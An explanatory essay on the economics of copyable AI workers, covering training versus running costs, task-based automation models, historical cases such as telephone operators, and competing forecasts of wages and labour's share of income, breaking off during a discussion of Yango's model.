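# How cheap copying of trained AI workers changes the way machines replace human labour

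## What can be copied in an AI worker, and what cannot

Automation means using machines for work that people used to do. Farmers once threshed grain by hand, and a single combine harvester now replaces dozens of them (Jones and Tonetti, 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I*). Machines have also replaced most elevator operators and typists. Over the long run, the displaced workers or their children found other paid work.

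An AI worker is a trained AI system that runs as an agent, using software tools over many steps to finish a task that an employer would otherwise pay a person to do. Training it is expensive, but its owner can then run as many copies as the available computers allow. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether the old pattern of machines replacing human labour will hold for AI workers, partly because they mean different things by "copyable".

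### The file and the running copy

Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up a model, which a computer can copy like any other file. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, offers all of them for download on its page *Kimi K3*. According to the chipmaker AMD (2026), the file takes up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

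Running the model takes much more than copying its file. AMD's engineers ran one instance of Kimi K3 on eight of the company's MI355X GPUs, the type of processor that does most AI computing. The weights alone filled about two thirds of each chip's memory. Kimi K3 uses only a small part of its weights for each token (a word or a fragment of one), but all of them have to stay loaded because the next token may need a different part. A single job that has to keep track of a million tokens of text would take up another 5% of the memory. By that estimate, about six such jobs would fill the machine, not counting various overheads. Short jobs need far less memory, and the engineers configured the same eight chips to accept up to 64 of them at once.

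Economists describe this difference as one between rival and non-rival goods. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990), which underlies much of modern growth theory, calls a good rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and non-rival if any number of people can use it at once. Most goods are rival. VoxEU's *New ideas about new ideas* gives the examples of a highway, which fills up with cars, and a surgeon, who has only so many hours. A design is non-rival. In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a new disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers to make 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no more engineering time, because both factories can use the same design.

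Weights are non-rival in this sense, but a running copy is rival because no other job can have the chips and electricity it is using. This distinction is slightly less sharp when several jobs share one loaded set of weights. Romer (1990), in *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*, illustrated such in-between goods with a swimming pool, where a second swimmer costs less to accommodate than the first until the lanes fill up. Eight chips running Kimi K3 work in much the same way, since adding a second job costs less than running the first until the chips reach capacity.

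Romer distinguished rivalry from excludability, an owner's power to keep others from using a good. When another manufacturer got hold of General Electric's turbine drawings, General Electric could still build turbines from them, but it had lost control over who else could. The same would be true of a company whose weights leaked. Most leading AI companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, which makes a non-rival good excludable. Moonshot gave up most of that control when it published Kimi K3.

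Romer used the ability to add to illustrate how a person's skill is tied to a body, which can be in only one place, working on one problem. Teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, and the skill is lost when its owner dies, whereas a formula or a piece of software outlives whoever wrote it. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (Farach, Cambon and Spataro, 2025) puts the cost of replicating a human worker at infinity because nobody can clone people. Romer's version is more useful, since employers and schools do produce additional accountants but have to pay for the training each time.

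Companies commonly train leading AI models on tens of thousands of GPUs, while each running copy needs only a few dozen, according to the research group Epoch AI. It calls this "train once, deploy many". Spending that much to educate one person would make no sense, because that person could never do more than one person's work. A model's owner can spread the training cost over every hour that every copy works.

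### What an hour of work costs

The arithmetic is short. Call the cost of training F and the cost of running the system for one hour of work c. Over N hours, the average cost of an hour is

F/N + c

Suppose that training costs $1 billion and that an hour of running costs $10. Both are round numbers chosen for the example.

| Hours of work (N) | Training cost per hour (F/N) | Running cost per hour (c) | Average cost per hour |
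|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1,000 | $10 | $1,010 |
| 10 million | $100 | $10 | $110 |
| 100 million | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| 1 billion | $1 | $10 | $11 |
| 10 billion | $0.10 | $10 | $10.10 |

About 500 full-time employees work a million hours in a year, and at that scale the AI worker is extremely expensive. At a billion hours, the yearly work of half a million people, training adds little to the average cost per hour. But the average never falls below $10, however large N becomes, because $10 is the marginal cost, the cost of one more hour. Copying the file does not reduce that cost.

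Copying a trained model's weights costs almost nothing, but running the model does not, because a thousand queries take roughly a thousand times the computing of one. People often overlook this when they say that AI workers have almost no marginal cost. Farach and colleagues write that a company can replicate "digital labor" at near-zero marginal cost and that an AI customer service agent handles a thousand queries as easily as one. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) makes a similar claim in *AI and the Economy*, that a trained model can often serve millions of users at minimal additional cost. The running cost may be small, and it has been falling, but it still matters when an economy wants billions of hours of work. American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, down from $1.15 in March, according to figures from the spending platform Ramp reported by Fortune (2026).

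Scale lowers the average cost of an AI worker, but it does not lower the training cost per hour of human work. Suppose it costs $200,000 to train someone who then works 80,000 hours over a career. Training adds $2.50 to the cost of each hour, on top of the wage. If an employer hires a thousand such people, training still adds $2.50 per hour, because the total training cost and the hours worked both grow a thousandfold.

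One reason the hourly cost may not fall as the table shows is that models age. Farach and colleagues point out that a better method can make a recent system obsolete almost overnight, so N covers only the hours a model works before its successor arrives. A company that spends $1 billion every year on a new model and sells 100 million hours of work a year stays at $20 an hour and never reaches $11.

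The other is the price, which competition normally pushes down towards marginal cost. At $10 an hour, the company in the example would cover its chips and electricity but never recover its $1 billion. Romer showed that any firm whose product depends on a costly non-rival input makes a loss if it sells at marginal cost. The company must therefore be able to charge more than c, which requires some power to keep others from using the weights. Where the weights are public, any firm with enough chips can offer the same AI worker without paying for the training.

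The number of chips also limits how many hours of work can be sold. A billion hours in one year means about 114,000 jobs running day and night. If every job needed eight chips to itself, as a single instance of Kimi K3 does, that would take more than 900,000 chips. If 64 jobs could share each set of eight, about 14,000 chips would be enough, though the jobs would slow each other down by an amount AMD did not measure. Epoch AI likewise calculates how many "digital workers" a company could deploy from the hardware it has, and notes that the supply of chips, unlike the human population, can double in a year.

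### A harvester, a program and an AI worker

An AI worker combines features of machines, which have long been cheaper than people at particular tasks, and software, which has been cheap to copy for decades.

| | One more unit requires | A new task requires |
|---|---|---|
| Combine harvester | Another machine, with its steel, engine and factory time | A different machine, which engineers must design and a factory must build |
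| Software package | A download and a little time on the user's computer | Programmers to write and test new code |
| AI worker | Chips and electricity for every hour of work, but no new training | Often only instructions and access to the right tools; sometimes further training, which then serves every copy |

The AI worker falls somewhere between the other two in the cost of an extra unit. It differs from earlier machines in the last column. A farmhand who lost work to the harvester could take a factory job, which the harvester could not do. But makers of AI models sell the same weights for very different jobs. Moonshot, for example, advertises Kimi K3 for software engineering, research reports, video editing and chip design. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) also points out that a single successful agent can hold many jobs at once because it can be copied.

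This flexibility is limited by what the model can do. Kimi K3 scored 91.2 on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate facts on the web, but 28.3 on Agents' Last Exam, another test of agents. If a model fails at a task, its copies will fail at it too. A copy also needs a robot to do physical work such as stacking shelves, and somebody has to build each robot, much as they build each harvester.

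### Tasks, substitution and three measures of how workers fare

Occupations are too broad for judging what a machine replaces. A bookkeeper enters invoices, chases late payers and explains the figures to the owner, and an AI system may be good at only some of these tasks. Economists therefore study tasks, units of work that a firm can assign to a person or a machine. In the model of Jones and Tonetti, a firm gives each task to whichever produces more of it per dollar, and a task is automated when the firm switches it from a person to a machine. If an AI worker costs $10 an hour and needs two hours to do what a person does in one, the firm switches once the person's wage rises above $20 an hour.

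What happens next depends on how readily one task can substitute for another. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures this for any two inputs. If the price of one input rises by 10% relative to the other, firms cut their relative use of it by about 5% when σ is 0.5 and by about 20% when σ is 2. Inputs with σ above 1 are called gross substitutes, and those with σ below 1 are called gross complements. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains complements using hammers and hands. When there are too few hands to swing them, extra hammers lose value and the hands gain it.

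A small calculation shows how much turns on this number. Jones and Tonetti combine tasks with a standard formula, which for two tasks reads

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts done of each task and Y is total output. Start with 10 units of each, and suppose that copies of an AI worker then raise the first task a hundredfold, to 1,000, while people go on supplying 10 units of the second. With σ at 0.5, output rises from 5 to 9.9, and no amount of the first task can push it past 10. With σ at 2, output goes from 40 to 1,210 and has no ceiling. Under the low value the human task is a weak link, one that limits the total however much of everything else gets done.

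Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by the economist Young that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as a whole at about 0.4 to 0.5, which makes them complements. They caution that this elasticity differs from the one between tasks, because firms can also respond by moving tasks from people to machines. The estimate is also weak evidence about machines that can do a bookkeeper's job, because it describes past machines, most of which could not do that job at any price.

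How workers fare can be measured in several ways. Employment is the number of people with paid work. The wage level is what the pay for an hour or a year of that work can buy. The labour share is the fraction of total income that people earn by working. The rest goes to the owners of capital, which includes machines, buildings and chips. Trammell and Patel put the capital owners' share in developed countries at between 20% and 40% historically, which leaves 60% to 80% for labour.

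Employment, wages and labour's share of income can move in different directions. Suppose an economy has an income of $100 billion and a million workers who earn $60,000 each, so labour's share is 60%. If income grows to $1 trillion and the same million people earn $120,000 each, employment is unchanged and wages have doubled, but labour's share has fallen to 12%. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy where computers can do all valuable work. In that model, people may still have jobs and on average earn more than before, yet labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. People could therefore still have work even if nearly all income goes to the owners of computers, so forecasts of the two outcomes don't contradict each other.

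Forecasts of what copyable AI workers will do to human labour fall into five views. Ben Thompson, of the newsletter Stratechery, expects people to keep creating new work that others value, as they did when farm labour declined, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. Trammell and Patel, whose essay Thompson was criticising, think this pattern ends once robots and computers can replace labour everywhere, because the machines then stay useful however many there are and their owners end up with nearly all income. The weak-link view, which Jones and Tonetti model, is that the tasks AI cannot do limit total output and so keep up the pay of the people who do them. Restrepo argues that computing power remains scarce even if AI can do everything, and that a person's wage can be as high as the value of the computing needed to do the same work. Others expect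 customers to keep paying for human-intrinsic goods, such as a live concert, whose value depends on a person having produced them.

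## The case that new jobs will keep appearing

Ben Thompson expects people to keep creating new work, as they have long done after each wave of machines. If that happened only by luck, nobody could count on it happening again. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, gave a reason why new work should keep appearing, and later studies of automation have borrowed their terms.

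### Displacement and reinstatement

Their model lines up the tasks in an economy from oldest to newest. Machines do the older tasks, up to a certain point, and people do the rest. Inventors can either automate a task that only people could do until then, or create a new task, which goes to people at first and makes the oldest task in the line obsolete.

Suppose an economy has ten tasks, buyers spend a tenth of their money on each, and people do six of them. Labour's share of income is then 60%, so if total income is $100 million and there are 1,000 workers, each earns $60,000. If a machine takes over one of the six tasks and nothing else changes, labour's share falls to 50% and each worker's pay falls to $50,000, which is called the displacement effect.

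Automation usually raises total income too. Firms automate tasks to save money, so the economy can produce more with the same people. Higher incomes then increase spending on every task, including the five that people still do. Economists call this the productivity effect. In the example, total income has to reach $120 million before workers earn $60,000 again. If it reaches $130 million, they earn $65,000, even though their share is still only 50%.

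The productivity effect can also be too weak to make up for the lost jobs. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment survey of forecasts, gives the example of four checkout kiosks and one supervisor replacing four cashiers. The kiosks don't lead shoppers to buy many more groceries, so the shop has no reason to hire the other three back.

In the reinstatement effect, a new task restores labour's share. If the task goes to people and replaces one that machines used to do, people again do six tasks out of ten.

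| Stage | Tasks people do | Total income | Labour share | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 of 10 | $100 million | 60% | $60,000 |
| A machine takes one task, output unchanged | 5 of 10 | $100 million | 50% | $50,000 |
| The same, but output rises 30% | 5 of 10 | $130 million | 50% | $65,000 |
| People get a new task | 6 of 10 | $130 million | 60% | $78,000 |

The labour share stays stable when new tasks arrive as fast as machines take over old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo expect the price of labour to keep these two rates balanced. Automation tends to raise output by more than it raises wages, so producing things with people becomes cheaper. For example, a firm might plan to give a task to a $10-an-hour AI worker once the human wage passes $20. If automation elsewhere pushes the wage down to $18, the firm keeps its employee. The lower wage also makes it more profitable to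 start a business that needs people, so inventors have less reason to automate and more reason to create new tasks.

This correction fails in the model if the long-run cost of renting machines is low enough relative to wages, and machines end up doing every task. Otherwise, automation and new tasks advance together in the long run. Acemoglu and Restrepo conceded in a research brief on the same work that nothing guarantees the incentive to create new tasks will be strong enough. When they added workers with different skills to the model, inequality rose during the transition, whether faster automation or a burst of new tasks had started it.

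Recent decades look worse for labour than the stable path. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) used industry data to estimate how much work automation had taken from people and how much new tasks had given them. They attributed slower employment growth over the previous three decades to automation taking work away faster, especially in manufacturing, new tasks adding less work, and productivity growing more slowly.

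### Eight decades of new job titles

Industry data show new tasks only indirectly. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) draws on a more direct record, the index of about 30,000 job titles that US Census Bureau staff use to classify jobs. People describe their job on the census form in their own words, and coders match each answer to a title in the index. When coders repeatedly see a job that fits no title, they tell their managers, who decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The team compared successive editions of the index up to 2018 and excluded titles that were only rewordings. For example, "Software applications developer" did not count as new because the index already had "Software developer".

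Titles added to the index include airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counselor in 1970, artificial intelligence specialist in 2000 and sommelier in 2010. Titles enter the index well after people start doing the work. Orville and Wilbur Wright described themselves as bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and as aeroplane inventors in the 1910 census, four decades before the index listed airplane designer.

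The team estimates that roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers. Tawil claims that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940, which overstates the finding because job titles are much narrower than professions. A new title often marks a new specialism in an old trade, such as solar installation for electricians, or a niche that has grown, such as nail care. Sommeliers existed before 2010, but there were too few for the Census Bureau to list them separately.

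The 60% is also approximate, because the bureau does not count how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that if 40 of an occupation's 100 titles were new, then 40% of its workers were in new work. When they checked this against individual answers from the 1940 census, occupations with a larger share of new titles did have more people in those titles, but less than proportionally, so the estimate could be too high. It could also be too low, because the bureau rarely deletes extinct titles, and old jobs that hardly anyone does still count toward each occupation's total. Even half the estimated share would mean tens of millions of jobs.

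The team then looked at which inventions led to new work by comparing the text of US patents since 1920 with two descriptions of each occupation. They counted a patent as automating if it resembled the workers' tasks. For example, a 1976 patent on automatic mail processing matched the job of mail handlers. They counted a patent as augmenting if it resembled what the occupation provides, since such an invention may improve or vary the service. A 1999 patent on strengthening fingernails, for instance, matched the work of nail technicians. A patent could be both, or could automate one occupation while augmenting another.

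Occupations exposed to many augmenting patents were usually exposed to many automating patents too, which makes their effects hard to separate. Researchers could still compare occupations where the balance differed. Occupations with 10% more augmenting patents gained new job titles about 1.7% faster over a decade, while automating patents made no clear difference. Within an industry, employment grew about one percentage point a decade faster in occupations with twice the exposure to augmenting patents, and about 1.6 points slower in those with twice the exposure to automating patents.

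Inventors may be drawn to growing occupations, so a correlation of this kind could arise even if inventions did not affect employment. Autor and colleagues therefore traced patents to breakthroughs two decades earlier, whose timing had little to do with the later job market. The estimated effects on employment were then larger, at roughly three points a decade in each direction. This is good evidence that some inventions create work for people. But the inventions that replaced workers did not generate new job titles in the same occupations, which is a reason not to treat new jobs as a by-product of automation.

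Consumer demand creates new kinds of jobs, as does technology. New job titles appeared faster in occupations that gained from changes in the age of the population, and slower in those that faced competition from Chinese imports after 1990. Tattooer and drama therapist were both added to the index, probably more because of changing tastes and rising incomes than because of new technology. If AI makes people richer, it is reasonable to expect more jobs of this sort.

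The record since 1980 is less encouraging. Before then, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, most of it has been in high-paid professions, followed by low-paid services, and workers without a college education have largely moved into the services. A 10% increase in augmenting patents went with about 2.6% more new job titles before 1980, but only 1.4% more after. Autor and colleagues also found signs that automation destroys more jobs than it used to, without a matching increase in the jobs augmentation creates, though they caution that their patent measures are too rough to settle this.

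### What happened to the telephone operators

In the early 1900s, telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. This was one of the most common jobs for young American women, and by 1920 the telephone company AT&T was the country's largest employer. Rotary dials then let callers make the connection themselves. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T introduced mechanical switching in over half of the American network, one city or exchange at a time.

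Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, collected the dates of these changes from AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles. They focused on 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people and compared the 261 that had switched to dialling by 1940 with similar cities that still used operators. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. The job made up only about 2% of this group's employment, but because turnover was high, its loss may have removed a possible first job for as many as 10% to 15% of the women in some cohorts.

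Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch to follow the operators from one census to the next, since many had married and changed their names. They compared operators in the converted cities with operators elsewhere, and with other working women of similar age and family situation in the same neighbourhoods. Ten years on, operators who had faced automation were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Some had found other jobs in the telephone industry, but others, especially the older ones, had left the workforce. Many would have stopped working by then anyway, which limits the size of the effect. For those who wanted to stay, telephone operating had been one of the few jobs open to women that could become a career.

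The young women who reached working age afterwards did much better, and their employment rate did not fall. More of them took typing and secretarial jobs at similar pay, and more took lower-paid jobs in food service. Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence of a significant, lasting fall in local wages, though wage data from the period are limited.

Dialling had only modest effects on the price and quality of phone service, so the productivity effect cannot explain this recovery. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries. In an earlier version of the paper, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) noted that neither clerical work nor food service was new to the economy. Businesses had found new places to use both kinds of work once more young women were available. That fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's account of employers finding uses for labour that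 automation has made plentiful, and it required no new occupations.

However, in manufacturing cities, and where the Great Depression had weakened demand, the loss of operators' jobs seems to have outweighed the new openings. The local economies that did adjust had the advantage that telephone switches could not type letters or serve lunch, so other employers still needed people for both. They also benefited from the slow pace of automation nationwide. Mechanical switching dates from the 1880s, and Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, found that AT&T took nearly a century to automate its operators' work.

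The historical case is much stronger for future workers than for those who already hold the jobs being mechanised. Tawil notes that after mechanised looms spread in the early nineteenth century, wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply and many thousands of artisans lost their work.

### How wages can rise while labour's share falls

Workers can also gain before any new task appears, as they did in the ten-task example once output grew by more than their share shrank. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, tried to work out whether real economies are in that position. They start from

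w = λ × (Y/L)

where w is the average hourly wage, λ is the labour share and Y/L is output per hour of work. Automation that lowers λ cuts the wage directly, but it also raises output per hour. The wage goes up if the second effect is larger.

They prove that the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. The proof assumes competition and constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both capital and hours of work doubles output, so the size of the economy does not matter. When machines are scarce, giving them more tasks spreads them too thinly, but when they are plentiful, people may be doing tasks that would add more to output, and so to wages, if machines did them.

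Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is above its wage-maximising level in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, so more automation would raise average wages. The effect is smallest in Italy and largest in Denmark. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the labour share, say from 60% to 59.4%, raises the average wage by 2.4%. Because workers then receive a smaller share of output, output per hour has to rise by about 3.4% to produce that gain. They calculate that the falling labour share produced about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other eleven countries, the labour share rose slightly after 1995, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6%.

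The theorem is more reliable than these estimates, which depend on the units used to measure capital. In the simplest version of the formula, where σ is 1, output per hour is proportional to k^(1−λ), where k is capital per hour of work. The wage is then highest when λ = 1/ln k. If k is $200, the labour share that maximises the wage is about 19%, far below the share in any of these countries. But if we measure the same capital in hundreds of dollars, k is 2 and 1/ln k is greater than 1, so wages would keep rising with the labour share up to 100%. The full formula allows other values of σ, but the American estimate, 0.92, is close to 1.

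The assumptions of competitive markets and constant returns are doubtful for AI workers. AI companies need some market power to recover their training costs, and Autor and Kausik say that if labour's share falls because firms have gained market power, wages should fall too, with no extra output to make up for it. An economy that doubled its chips and its workforce would not have to train the same model twice, so it could more than double its output. The result also concerns the average wage, which can rise while pay in some sectors falls.

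### Why people might keep getting the new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people have a comparative advantage over machines in new tasks, and that the advantage is larger the newer the task, so new tasks in their model go to people. Without this assumption, a new task could go straight to a machine and create no new work for people. Census job titles cannot test the assumption, because people fill in the forms and report only the work that people do. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that automation may well create new tasks for machines, which they have no way to measure.

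People who expect new jobs to keep appearing can argue that new work usually calls for expertise gained through study, an apprenticeship or practice, and that few people have this expertise at first. Autor and colleagues found that new work seems to pay better than older work in the same occupation, possibly because it is more specialised. Tawil reports the related argument that AI models struggle in situations far from their training data and, unlike employees, do not keep learning from each day's work. There is little data to train on for a task that nobody has done before. This argument holds only while models have these weaknesses, which developers are trying to remove.

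New jobs may also come from higher demand. The optimists in Tawil's survey think AI will raise productivity so much that people will have more to spend, including on work centred on human contact. This would create jobs even if machines got better at everything else, as long as customers still wanted a person to do that work.

Cheap labour gives employers a reason to look for new uses for people, as they did in the cities where machines replaced telephone operators. But it does not guarantee that people will get the new work, because someone who can do a new task for $18 an hour still loses it to a machine that does it for $10. Restrepo's later model assumes that computers can do all valuable work, so it drops the premise that people will have an advantage in new tasks.

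People can keep a share of the work without keeping any task forever, but the size of that share depends on how long they keep each new task. In the earlier example of an economy with ten tasks, if one new task appears every ten years and people keep each for sixty, they have six of the ten tasks at any moment. Some critics fear that AI copies will take over new tasks sooner. If machines took over each task after only ten years, people would have one task out of ten. To keep six, they would need new tasks to appear six times as often.

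## The case that copyable workers end the old pattern

Economists who doubt that new jobs will keep pace with AI start by noting that machines raised wages in the past because, like hammers, they needed people to use them. Trammell and Patel compare the owners of machines to the owners of desert oases, who earn less in total if they all keep digging until water is plentiful.

Trammell and Patel give several reasons to think this describes the past. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not readily replace labour in the American economy. Among the most advanced economies, those with more capital per worker tend to pay a smaller share of income to the owners of capital. Growth in the leading economies has also been roughly steady for centuries. If machines had been able to build more machines with hardly any people, each new invention could have permanently raised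 the growth rate.

An AI worker is capital that can do the work that human workers do. An investor who buys more chips can run more copies, so investment now adds workers as well as tools. The argument about what this does to wages is more than thirty years old.

### A lawyer who can copy herself

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson imagined "uploads", computer models of particular human brains that behave as the original people would. Nobody has made one, but each copy of an upload would arrive already trained, as copies of AI workers do. In Hanson's example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an upload who works as a contract lawyer, and she agrees if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. The copy could even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its fees.

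Copying a contract lawyer stays profitable as long as lawyers' pay is above the minimum she would accept, so copying continues until pay falls to that minimum. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, many of the original ones have lost their work, and a large fraction of the profession may be copies of one person.

Hanson later expanded the idea into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for brain emulation. Interviewed for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he said that the wage for each kind of job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training one em divided by the number of copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get a second capable em to compete. For an AI worker, the first two parts are the running cost c and the training cost per copy, F/N. If training a lawyer costs $200,000 and that cost is spread across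 a million copies, each copy has to earn back only 20 cents of it.

The last part of the formula is competition, because pay falls to the running cost only if rival suppliers offer comparable workers. A company with the only trained AI lawyer could charge almost as much as human lawyers do. Hanson expected some families of copies to limit their own numbers to control prices. With AI workers, unlike uploads, the owner decides how many to run, so the price of their work has to cover chips and electricity but not a standard of living that the copy would accept. Restrepo likewise ties a person's wage to the cost of the computing that could replace them.

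Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) puts the argument into a standard growth model. Total labour is human labour plus the labour of machines that can replace it. While such machines are too expensive to use, wages rise in step with output per person. Investors start buying them once a machine's earnings cover interest plus the drop in its price while they own it. People then compete with machines for the same work, and wages fall about as fast as computer prices. With computer prices halving every two years, and other figures that Hanson considered conservative, the world economy's growth rate in the model jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year. One reason is that the number of machine workers, unlike the human population, can grow as fast as employers want.

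In a second version of the model, computers take over jobs gradually, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. Hanson gives an example in which machines go from doing a quarter of all job types to three quarters in four years. Output per person more than doubles in that time, but people keep only a third of the job types they had. By his equations, the human wage falls by about a quarter.

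People could still grow richer in this model if they owned a constant fraction of the capital, including the machine workers. Anyone who lived on wages alone would grow poorer. But Hanson noted that he had not considered new kinds of jobs, which are central to the case for optimism.

### A race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the path to artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can perform every task people can. The model ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do all of the tasks, and machines become able to do more of them as technology improves.

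In this model, wages can collapse even when σ is below 1 and some tasks are still done only by people. Suppose an economy has 100 people, machines that can do the work of 1,000 people, and 110 equally important tasks, with σ at 0.5. The table below shows the results of Korinek and Suh's formula for these numbers, with output and the wage both set at 100 before any automation.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
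|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 110 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 55 of 110 | 364 | 331 | 91% |
| 77 of 110 | 719 | 466 | 65% |
| 88 of 110 | 962 | 370 | 38% |
| 100 of 110 | 1,100 | 100 | 9% |

When machines can do 55 tasks, each of those tasks gets the equivalent of about 18 workers, while each human task gets fewer than two. The human tasks are weak links, so people earn far more than machines. When machines can do 100 tasks, the 100 people all work on the last ten. Every task gets the equivalent of ten workers, and since people are no scarcer per task than machines, they earn the same. Tasks that only people can do therefore protect wages only if there are enough of them to keep people busy.

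The table applies to a fixed stock of machines. But automation makes machines more profitable, so investors build more of them, and people become scarce again relative to machines. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation and simulated four versions of it.

| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
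| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

After the collapse in the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. If some tasks always remain, the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds. With the numbers used in the simulations, wages keep rising in the long run as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. Wages rise fastest at 9%, so moderate automation is better for workers than very slow automation.

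Copying makes the unfavourable outcomes more likely because a newly trained skill reaches every copy at once, while manufacturers must still build the chips one by one.

Korinek and Suh found a worse outcome when production also depends on an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. If that input receives 10% of income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years, and by year 25 a person earns no more than a machine. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* similarly argues that scarce inputs could push wages below what a person needs to live. This danger may be distant, since Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive about 5% of world income, with few signs of a rise.

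### How long a new task stays human

Copying also weakens the advantage that slow training has given skilled workers. When demand for a skill jumps, schools and employers have to teach each person separately, so those who already have the skill can earn high pay for years. A developer who teaches a model that skill can offer copies to every employer at once, up to the number the available chips can run. But Hanson conceded in 1994 that a labour market takes time to absorb new workers, because every job is a little different and people learn most of the work from colleagues.

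The other is the head start that people have in new tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed. Korinek and Suh argue that these tasks are new only at the level of job descriptions. Their example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. It involves deciding what result is wanted, writing an instruction, reading and judging the answer, and choosing whether to try again, all of which people could do long before the job existed. A model that has already learned the parts of a new job may be able to do the work as soon as a company invents the job. Combining the parts can also be difficult, but Korinek and Suh count planning as another basic task that machines may learn.

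Suppose 100 new tasks appear every year. If people did each one for 30 years before machines took it over, they would have 3,000 of these tasks at any time. If machines took over after three years, they would have only 300.

The shorter period also makes retraining less worthwhile. Someone who needs two years to learn a new task could practise it for 28 years in the first case but only one year in the second. Many people would not bother, and employers might give the task to copies from the start.

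AI may also speed up the creation of new tasks by helping companies invent products and services, but tasks would have to appear ten times as fast to make up for the shorter time before machines take them over. Neither Hanson nor Korinek and Suh measured how long that time is, so their argument shows how the old pattern could end but doesn't establish that it has.

### When wages fall and when only labour's share does

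In a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital because they expect nearly all income to go to its owners. Their forecast requires only that machines be plentiful and that everything people buy have a machine-made version that buyers consider a reasonable alternative. Machines would not have to do every job, and they add that people might still work, and for high wages.

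Trammell and Patel also doubt that governments could prevent this by steering inventors towards technology that needs workers. They argue that if labour keeps a fixed share of a growing economy, wages keep rising, which makes replacing workers more profitable and so encourages automation. The same incentive operates in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, where falling wages discourage automation.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), a later essay by Trammell, notes that labour's share of income falls towards zero in every standard growth model if automation goes far enough. It compares workers in such a world to Italians today, who receive a small share of the world's income but earn more than they would if they were the only people on Earth.

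In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell examined the common intuition that nobody will pay a person well if a robot can do the same work for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. This is true of a single trade, where adding many robots drives down the price of the work. But if robots can do everything, the same kilowatt-hour produces a lot of valuable goods, so electricity becomes expensive. For the economy as a whole, adding robots is like adding people. If the population, tools and buildings all double, employers have no reason to pay each worker less.

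In one of Trammell's formulas, σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 2. If capital grows from 100 units to 10,000 while labour stays at one unit, the wage rises from 11 to 101, but labour's share of income falls from 9% to 1%. Wages could still fall if more robots left each worker with less land and fewer raw materials, or if investors moved their money from equipment that people use to production that needs no people, leaving workers with fewer tools.

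Trammell also argues in the post that Korinek and Suh's earlier calculation of where wages would settle after full automation depends on an arbitrary choice about which features of today's economy to keep fixed. He says Korinek agreed that there was no particular justification for that choice. This criticism does not affect the race between automation and investment, but it means that "collapse" is an unreliable guide to how poor workers would be.

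Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, calculated how high σ has to be for labour's share to fall, and how high for wages to fall. In this model,

Y = K^α × (h^ρ + (φa)^ρ)^((1−α)/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Output Y depends on physical capital K (such as buildings and ordinary machinery), hours of human work h, and AI capital a, whose productivity is φ. Physical capital receives a share α of income, which Yango sets at 0.33. The parameter σ measures how easily AI replaces labour.

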